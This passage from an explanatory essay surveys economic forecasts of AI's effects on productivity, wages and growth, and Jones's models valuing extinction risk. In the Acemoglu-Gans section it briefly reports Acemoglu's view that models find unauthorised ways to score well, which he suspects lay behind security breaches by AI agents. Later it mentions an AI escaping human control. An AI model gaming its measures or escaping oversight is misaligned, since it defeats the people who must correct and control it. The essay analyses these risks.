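A 10% gain over ten years would add about one percentage point a year, roughly doubling the recent growth rate of US productivity. That would require AI to affect more work than Acemoglu counts as exposed, and firms to find it worth using for all of that work. If labour is 53.5% of costs and AI saves on nothing else, the 40% saving would require firms to cut their labour costs on these tasks by about 75%. To save that much, AI would have to do most of the work itself for a small fraction of the wages, rather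 than just make staff a quarter faster.

### How well the inputs have aged

The estimates of savings come from experiments with old models. Noy and Zhang's participants used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programming experiment used a tool built on GPT-3. The exposure ratings are less outdated because Eloundou and colleagues also counted tasks that future software built on language models might do.

The 23% is the weakest input. Acemoglu acknowledges that extending it from computer vision to all AI is a significant step, and that he had no equivalent estimate for other kinds. The figure is probably too low for language models, because an office can subscribe to a chatbot, while a factory that wants cameras to spot defective parts may need a system trained on its own products.

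Newer tests of AI on realistic work give mixed results. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes two. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations that take professionals seven hours on average. Expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take people several days, and the best system in March 2026 matched the human standard on only 4.17% of them. That score is probably out of date, because if AI's time horizons have kept doubling at the rate METR reports, they have grown more than fourfold since March 2026.

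All three inputs should therefore be higher now, though nobody knows by how much. As an illustration, suppose that 30% of work is exposed, AI is worth using for half of it, and labour savings are 45%:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.535 = 3.6%

That is more than five times Acemoglu's baseline but still only about 0.35 percentage points a year. His estimate looks too low with updated inputs, but the updated figure is still far from explosive growth.

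Forecasts of explosive growth depend on effects that the formula leaves out. Acemoglu excluded AI's effect on science because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years, and new products and tasks partly because the industry was concentrating on automation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that these effects are the most important ones. It argues that even a moderate shift towards research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth.

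Evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes this objection stronger than it was in 2024. But AI research happens on computers, while a new drug must still be tested in patients. As of May 2026, AI Frontiers found no upturn in US patents per researcher and no reduction in the time drug approvals take.

Acemoglu accepts that his forecast depends on what AI can do. He told Fortune (2026) that the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking, is "really relevant for these productivity projections". He doubts that AGI is close, because current models can't sense the mood of a group or connect ideas from distant fields. He therefore disagrees with AI developers about AI as well as economics.

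### Tasks without a clear measure of success

Acemoglu considers a task easy to learn if there is a reliable way to tell whether it went well and a simple link between actions and results, as with boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on the patient's history and many rare conditions, and no large collection of confirmed diagnoses exists for AI to learn from. A model then has to imitate what doctors usually do, so it tends to perform about as well as an average doctor, which limits the savings.

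AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu's position with Korinek's view that tasks lie on a continuum of difficulty, and that AI will manage harder ones as developers add computing power and data. Models have passed medical licensing and bar exams, but exams have answer keys, which makes them easy in Acemoglu's sense. The GDPval result is better evidence against him, since its judges compared whole pieces of professional work. METR's finding that none of the tests designed by AI were useful supports him, because designing a good test has no simple measure of success.

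The distinction matters less within the formula than this debate suggests, since it lowers the estimate only from 0.66% to 0.53%. It matters more for work that Acemoglu doesn't count as exposed, including much of nursing, teaching and the skilled trades. If AI learns to do these jobs well, the 20% figure will be far too low.

### Slow adoption

Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20, according to AI Frontiers. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans explains that electricity raised productivity significantly only after whole systems of production changed. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building around the flow of work.

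Firms pay for this kind of reorganisation before they benefit from it, so measured productivity may stay flat or dip before it rises. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Acemoglu cites research in which the flat part lasts at least 20 years for digital technologies. His formula leaves out these costs, which is one reason he considers even 0.66% an upper limit.

Good technology can also fail to reach users. In the July essay, Acemoglu gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing from it for the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems.

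Law slows adoption further in some fields. A hospital that wants AI to read scans needs a product that satisfies medical device rules, an insurer that will pay for its use, and clarity about who is liable if the AI misses a tumour. The EU's AI Act adds requirements by classing medical AI as high-risk.

Optimists reply that AI can speed up its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, but AI can write the code that connects it to a company's systems and draft the documents that regulators require. Investors will also pay to remove obstacles if the returns are high enough. This reply is convincing for paperwork and programming, but weaker where the delay comes from people who have to agree or accept responsibility, such as a medical board that meets four times a year.

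AI will probably spread much faster in some industries than in others. ChatGPT reached about 100 million monthly users in two months, but trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around AI.

### Cost disease

Even rapid progress in some industries can leave overall growth low. The economist William Baumol showed that sectors where productivity hardly improves, such as health care and education, take up a growing share of the economy. Employers in these sectors have to match rising wages elsewhere, so their services become more expensive, but people keep buying them.

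Suppose that half of all work produces goods and the other half is care, and that people always want the two in the same proportions. AI raises output per hour by 10% a year in goods and not at all in care. Total output grows by 4.8% in the first year. But making goods takes fewer workers every year, so people move into care, where output per hour stays the same. Growth falls to 2.6% in the eleventh year and 1.2% in the twenty-first, even though output per hour in goods still rises by 10% a year.

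The argument holds only as long as AI doesn't improve care and teaching. If robots and AI tutors could do that work too, no large sector would be left to slow growth, and some models of full automation predict explosive growth in that case. But people who pay for care and teaching may be paying partly for another person's attention, which machines can't make cheaper.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

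Some computer scientists also expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor see most advances in generative AI so far as inventions, so progress on benchmarks is weak evidence of how soon the economy will change.

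They also distinguish capability from reliability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time, if errors are independent and it can't correct them. If nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong, someone has to check them all, which uses up much of the saving. Tawil reports that, in Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests, OpenAI's models from the end of 2025 were not much more reliable than those from 18 months earlier. METR's time horizons are based on a 50% success rate, so they can grow quickly while a model remains too unreliable to work without supervision.

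oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The objection is fair. Slow diffusion supports a forecast about the next ten or twenty years, but it doesn't tell us what AI will eventually be able to do. It is also a poor guide to misuse, which needs only one capable user.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that normal technologies have mild or predictable effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that cases of "AI psychosis" and the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many people had predicted did not materialise.

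### Estimates between the extremes

Several forecasters use methods like Acemoglu's and get larger results. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) starts from the same two factors but counts more work as exposed and bases the speed of adoption on earlier digital technologies. It predicts that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. According to AI Frontiers, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5 points.

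In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula using inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his, entirely because of the different inputs.

Over ten years, these yearly figures add up to about 5% for the OECD, 7% for Aghion and Bunel, 16% for Goldman Sachs and less than 1% for Acemoglu. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected annual TFP growth to rise by 0.2 points by 2030, which is more than Acemoglu's estimate implies but less than the OECD's. Acemoglu's forecast is low even among economists who expect AI to change growth only modestly.

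### Small gains and serious harm

Acemoglu thinks AI could do substantial harm even if it raises productivity only slightly. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he calls AI dangerous, but he thinks giving in to fear is the worst response.

Under his formula, small productivity gains can accompany widespread job losses. If AI took over a tenth of all work but was only 5% cheaper than the people it replaced, TFP would rise by 0.5%. Many workers would have to find other work, and the economy would gain very little with which to compensate them.

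In his 2025 paper, Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, raising capital's share of national income by about 0.3 percentage points. He expects it to affect inequality between groups of workers less than earlier automation did, because it reaches a wider range of people, though wages may fall slightly for women with little education.

He also warns that some of AI's new products could increase GDP while making people worse off. He bases this on an experiment in which students valued using TikTok or Instagram at an average of $53 a month, but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone they knew, including themselves, off the platform. Treating each $53 of revenue as a $19 loss to users, he calculates what would happen if manipulative products and cyberattacks added 2% to GDP:

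2% × 19/53 ≈ 0.72%

In Acemoglu's calculation, GDP would rise by 2%, while people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. He calls the calculation very speculative, since it applies students' feelings about two apps to the whole of digital advertising and computer security. But it illustrates a problem with using GDP to judge how much harm AI does.

He and the economist Simon Johnson also argue in *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, published in The Geneva Observer, that the largest AI companies overwhelmingly prefer replacing workers to making them more productive, and that workers who keep their jobs will face more intrusive and demeaning monitoring and control.

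Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor propose "pro-worker" AI as an alternative. Their definition, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), covers technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable. Acemoglu's paper describes one example, a tool that gives an electrician reliable advice about an unfamiliar fault.

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy around it. If automation makes a service much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment rises. Conversely, a tool that helps every electrician do twice as many repairs could put some out of work if the number of faults stays the same. If Tadepalli is right, pro-worker tools are hard to identify in advance, but companies can still choose whether to build a tool for electricians or a replacement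 for them.

### The exchange between Acemoglu and Gans

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026, along with Gans's answers. Acemoglu began by asking whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He thinks AI developers may be training models to maximise measures of success that can't fully capture what people want. The models then find unauthorised ways to score well, as he suspects happened in recent security breaches by AI agents. He calls such a model a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it.

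Unlike the danger that many AI developers describe, this one doesn't require AI to become smarter than people. Gans answers that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that AI safety researchers have long worried about this combination. He is right that distorted goals don't rule out great ability, and if anything, a capable system with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incapable one.

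Acemoglu and Gans disagree more sharply about what to do. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe uses, which Gans compares to the way people handle dangerous pathogens. Gans objects that confining AI would prevent experiments and leave discovery to a few organisations, and that most people would not be using AI today if governments had done this from the start. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, since societies have learned to manage people, who have distortions of their own.

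His approach suits limited, reversible harms, such as those from a faulty tool that a company can withdraw. It is much less suited to an engineered pandemic, where the first mistake could kill millions. Acemoglu's walls make more sense there, though applying them to every use of AI would give up benefits where the dangers are small.

Acemoglu agrees that AI is potentially "very important and transformative", so he doesn't expect its effects to stay small forever. He argues that anything so important needs democratic control. He denies that political polarisation, the complexity of the technology, competition between companies or the good intentions of their leaders justify leaving AI's direction to experts. Gans shares part of this concern. He thinks people at AI companies build their own preferences into the models they train, and that the public may not notice the resulting biases.

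## Economic models in which AI transforms growth and wages

Acemoglu's formula leaves out AI's effect on research and assumes that people keep most tasks. Other economists drop one or both of these assumptions but still use standard growth theory. In some of their models, the economy doubles every few years while wages collapse. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers.

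### Growth from ideas

In most modern growth theory, living standards rise in the long run because people discover ideas, such as a better chip design, that everyone can use at once. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from a standard equation for the growth of technology:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers raises the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the growth rate, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

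If the number of human researchers is fixed, growth in technology (A) slows towards zero as A rises. Growth stays steady only if research effort grows too, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. If λ/β is 1/3, a research workforce that grows 3% a year keeps technology growing at 1% a year.

Now suppose that machines do the research while people are still needed to produce everything else. The number of machines grows in line with the economy's output, and output grows in line with A × L, where L is the number of workers. Putting A × L in place of R gives:

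growth rate of A = c × (A × L)^λ / A^β = c × L^λ × A^(λ − β)

Better technology now makes more machine researchers possible, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find. If λ is larger than β, the first effect is stronger and growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth fades unless the population grows. The table shows one case of each, with a constant population and technology that initially grows at 2% a year.

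| | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1/3 | 5 |
| Growth once technology has doubled | 1% | 2.6% |
| Growth once technology has quadrupled | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Time to the first doubling | 50 years | 30 years |
| Time from the first doubling to the second | 100 years | 23 years |

In the right-hand column, technology would become infinite after 125 years. Economists call this a singularity, and the equation would have to stop applying before then. The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. If AI also raised research effort tenfold at the start, growth would begin at 6.3% instead of 2%, and the singularity would come after about 40 years.

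### Which side of the threshold

The two ratios in the table come from estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about 1/3 for the US economy. In semiconductors, chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which implies a ratio of 5. That figure is too high if chipmakers also benefited from other industries' ideas.

These estimates are for human researchers, and machines may do better. Researchers' average ability has fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. Correcting for the fall in ability raises the economy-wide estimate to about 3/5, still below the threshold of 1. For AI software, estimates are above 1. So automated research could plausibly make progress in chips and software accelerate without doing the same for the whole economy.

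Even if growth eventually fades, it could surge first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which advances in each speed up research in the others, and higher output funds more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. The model is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, so the six-year figure depends on those trends continuing. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*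 gives the researchers' subjective estimates for three separate feedback loops. They put the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

Trammell and Korinek also describe ways in which automated research could fail to speed up growth. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers there are. Research may also need information from real factories and hospitals, and that information grows only as fast as the economy. And companies invest in inventions expecting to profit until someone makes a better one, so if inventions came too quickly, few would be worth paying for.

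### Machines that build machines

Growth accelerates much more easily if machines can also do the work of production. Suppose output is A × K^α, where K is the stock of machines and other capital, and α (alpha) is capital's share of income. Machines still grow in line with output, but now they help to produce more machines, so the condition for acceleration becomes:

λ/β > 1 − α

If machines did all the work and only land and other natural resources remained scarce, α would be about 0.95, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income. The threshold would then be 0.05, far below Bloom's estimate of 1/3.

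Automated production raises growth even if research never speeds up. With a constant population, output in this model eventually grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, where α is capital's share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year when capital's share is a third, roughly what it is today, and by 20% when it is 95%. Trammell and Korinek therefore consider automated production a more reliable route to rapid growth than automated research. This view gives robots a larger role than AI developers usually do in their warnings.

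Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising within a year to at least 30% above its previous record. At that rate, the economy doubles about every 2.6 years. They think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are "about even", but they warn against placing much confidence in this estimate, because the models go far beyond the conditions economists have tested.

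One of their arguments requires no new ideas, only cheap AI workers. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that society invests. A rough estimate of how much computing the brain does, combined with the hardware prices of the time, gave a cost of $15,000 per AI worker. At that cost, growth is explosive if s is at least 20%, which is a normal investment rate by historical standards.

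The result is very sensitive to that cost. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, society would have to invest all of its output, and if it needed a tenth as much, 4% would be enough. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot's body, so the calculation fits desk work such as accounting better than physical work such as plumbing.

### When machines can do every task

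*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages during that transition. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them and assumes they are automated in that order, starting with the simplest. In the model, people can do every task, and output depends on all of them.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | rise steadily |
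| Baseline AGI | every task within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | every task within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, but some always remain | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually by 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios. The AGI scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which machines eventually reach. No firm will then pay a person more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same work. Business as usual assumes that there are always harder tasks for people to move into, and these tasks become more valuable as machines make everything else abundant.

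The speed of automation also affects wages, because each newly automated task needs machines to do it. If society automates tasks faster than it builds machines, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and their wages fall. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes wages grow by 2% a year in the long run, and automating 9% makes them grow by 18% a year. If 15% are automated each year, wage growth is only 6% a year, and if more than 18% are, wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people.

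Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that they won't later collapse. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where capital is plentiful, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

The 18% growth rate follows directly from the numbers they chose. A unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, of which 0.10 replaces worn-out capital and 0.04 compensates savers for waiting. Dividing the rest by 2, a measure of how much people prefer steady consumption, gives:

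(0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18%

If a unit of capital produced only 0.3 units, growth would be 8%. Wages would still collapse, so the wage result depends less on capital's assumed productivity than the growth rate does.

The collapse depends on the assumption that technology advances only through automation. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research too, wages and output both grow faster and faster. But if scarce natural resources such as minerals or land earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even under business as usual. We therefore can't determine from economic theory alone whether full automation would raise or lower wages.

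Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as the existing population, wages don't change once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, total pay for existing workers rises, though those whose skills overlap most with the immigrants' may earn less. People might also keep some work because customers want a human to do it, as in childcare, sport or religious services.

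### Held back by the slowest task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised the strongest objection to these forecasts of rapid growth. If output depends on many tasks, the ones machines can't do will limit it. Baumol's cost disease is one example, but the argument also applies within a single firm or laboratory. AI that designs a thousand drugs a day won't cure many more patients if testing each drug still takes years.

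Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, with one unit of work going into each, and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output is then 1 divided by the average of 1/x, where x is the amount of each task done. If AI can do some of the tasks in unlimited quantities, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks.

| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
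|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI could do unlimited work in half of all tasks, the economy would become at most four times as large. If that increase took 20 years, the economy would grow by about 7% a year, or about 3.5% if displaced workers stayed idle. Very large gains would come only if machines took over most of the remaining tasks.

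Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and use US data to estimate their effect. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that they found output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. But *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Growth therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI improves and spreads, as well as on weak links.

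The main reply is that weak links delay explosive growth but don't prevent it if machines eventually learn every task. Trammell and Korinek respond to the usual objection, that people will invent new tasks as they always have, by pointing out that human abilities are finite, so machines with all of them could do the new tasks too. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

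This reply works in principle but leaves the timing uncertain. The last few per cent of tasks matter most in these models, and we can learn least about them from current AI systems.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link, such as the financial system, can be enough to break the whole chain.

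### Who loses when output rises

Output rises in all of Korinek and Suh's main scenarios, including those where wages collapse. Their model has a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so it gains more as an owner than it loses in wages. Real households own very different amounts of capital, so some could lose more in wages than they gain as owners.

Suppose that output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share of income falls from 55% to 20%. Total pay falls from 55 to 40, and income from capital rises from 45 to 160. A household that earns an average amount from both sources becomes twice as rich, but one that lives only on its wages loses 27% of its income. Taxes, public ownership or widespread share ownership could make up for that loss, since the economy produces 100 more units of income. Households that live on wages are therefore harmed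 if the gains are not distributed, which is more likely if ordinary people lose their economic leverage, as Amodei fears.

The other source of harm is how slowly people change jobs. The workers in Korinek and Suh's main model move instantly to whichever tasks still need them, so nobody is ever unemployed. In reality, an accountant who wants to become a nurse has to retrain first. If wages recovered after nine years, that would also be too late for many people who lost their jobs in their late fifties. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more while most workers' labour loses value.

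Slowing automation could help workers, but it would mean giving up a growing share of output. Trammell and Korinek think it would probably be very inefficient, and so very difficult, to steer technology permanently towards helping workers instead of replacing them.

### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Korinek and three other economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, published a statement calling for just this kind of steering. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists more than 200 initial signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement makes three claims:

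- AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to steer AI towards complementing people.

The laureates include Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reports that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000 within days.

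John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Acemoglu replied that companies are already steering AI towards replacing people, so its direction needs to change. Cochrane's objection is strong against rules that favour particular uses of AI, since it is hard to know in advance which tools will help workers, but it has little force against the call for better research, which would give policymakers the knowledge he says they lack.

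The statement does show some change within the profession, since prominent economists who disagree about the likely size of AI's effects are willing to say publicly that a transformation is possible and worth preparing for. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, writes that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption, and that Brynjolfsson, who had been puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections, now shares a platform with him.

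But people could sign without making a new forecast. Axios attributes the broad agreement to the text's "tight and vague" wording. People also chose whether to sign, so the signatories are not a representative sample of economists. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

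The statement includes no estimates of the probability that AI will become radically more powerful, the growth rate, the number of jobs lost or the cost of its proposals. An economist could consistently sign it whether they give rapid progress a 14% chance, the average in the survey by Karger and colleagues, or a 90% chance.

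## How economists value a risk of extinction, and what asset prices show

Most of these growth models leave out the chance that AI kills everyone. The Stanford economist Charles Jones included both rapid growth and extinction in one calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in American Economic Review: Insights in 2024. He estimates how large a risk would be worth taking under different assumptions, but doesn't try to settle whether society should stop developing AI.

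### Growth against survival

In Jones's main model, a society decides once whether to use advanced AI. If it does, everyone dies at once with probability δ (delta). If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Using AI is worthwhile if:

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

U is expected utility, a measure of how good people's lives are, added up over all future years with later years counting for less. Being dead counts as zero. The largest acceptable risk is therefore:

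δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

The answer depends heavily on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones assumes that a year of life in the US is worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 compared with $40,000). With γ at 2 and today's average consumption counted as 1, utility in a year is then:

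u = 7 − 1/c

Utility today is 6, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that society discounts the future by another 1% a year. Adding up all future years gives:

Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

The table gives the largest acceptable risk for three values of γ. The last column assumes that AI makes consumption infinite straight away.

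| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones finds the 93% unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, almost exactly the cutoff when γ is 2. On these assumptions, a small change in either the estimate or the cutoff would reverse the decision.

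Jones also considers a danger that builds up over time. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, and each year adds 10% to consumption and a 1% chance of extinction. It should stop when the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life equals the yearly growth. That value starts at 6, so the product is 6%, less than the 10% gain, and society should begin. The product rises because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction for 57% more consumption. If γ is 1, it should continue for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the product is 12% from the start, and society should never begin.

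Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, the same rule implies a maximum acceptable yearly risk of 1.7% for someone with average US consumption, 4% for someone with half as much, and 0.8% for someone with twice as much. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. If wages collapse, as in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, people who live on their wages would bear the risk but gain little or nothing from the growth.

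### Why longer lives change the answer

If AI also cures diseases and halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. Longer lives account for almost all of this, since the formula gives about 26% even if AI adds nothing to growth.

Extra consumption brings less and less utility, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year. The years of life lost to extinction can therefore be compared directly with the years gained from medicine.

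The result depends on the assumption that the medical progress requires dangerous AI. If safer, more specialised systems could find most of the cures, those cures wouldn't justify the risk. Jones also presents the doubling of life expectancy as an illustration, not a forecast.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. In the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, Jones lowers the discount rate until the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, because the future lives lost to extinction count for more. But it rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too.

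Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out safety research and the option to wait. Suppose the risk is 4%, just below the cutoff, and ten years of safety work would halve it. With γ at 2, using AI now gives an expected utility of 328, while waiting gives about 331. So waiting can be better even when the risk is small enough to accept. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that adds a pause to Jones's model, also finds that pausing is best for some parameter values.

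In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but many people think the chance of extinction is worse because nobody would survive to rebuild.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The same value of life can be used to set a budget. US policymakers value a statistical life at around $10 million. This doesn't mean that anyone would die for that sum. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth:

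1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

That $100,000 is more than a year of US GDP per person, as Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 5% of GDP. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even when it gives no weight to future generations.

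The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed a fifth of it would be worth $20,000 per person. Nobody has measured how much an extra dollar of safety spending reduces the chance of extinction, and the effect probably depends on the danger. In his slides, Jones describes someone using AI to design a lethal virus that spreads for three weeks before causing symptoms. Early detection and better protective equipment would help against such a virus but would do little against an AI that escapes human control.

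The probability matters just as much. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. For an average person, that means at least a 0.2% risk of death. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.2% risk would be worth $20,000. This multiplication doesn't work for large risks, because it would value avoiding a 10% risk at $1 million per person, more than most people could ever pay.

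According to *preventing the terminator scenario*, a newsletter post about Jones's model, the best level of spending on safety is 5.9% of GDP a year if it can cut the risk by 20%, and 29.5% in a case that gives weight to people's descendants. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of all future people, because that could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Their argument avoids the dispute over future generations, but it still requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and what the spending would achieve.

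### A test from interest rates

One way to look for a probability is to study what investors do with their money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from people's reasons for saving. Someone who expects to be far richer in 2045 has little reason to save for that year, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If many people thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to bring great wealth or extinction. In the simplest case:

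r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption. ρ (rho) is people's impatience plus the yearly chance of extinction, and σ (sigma) is their willingness to move consumption between years. In simple models, 1/σ equals Jones's γ. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Uncertainty works in the opposite direction, because people save more when they might end up poor. If growth varies around its average in the usual bell-curve way, the formula becomes:

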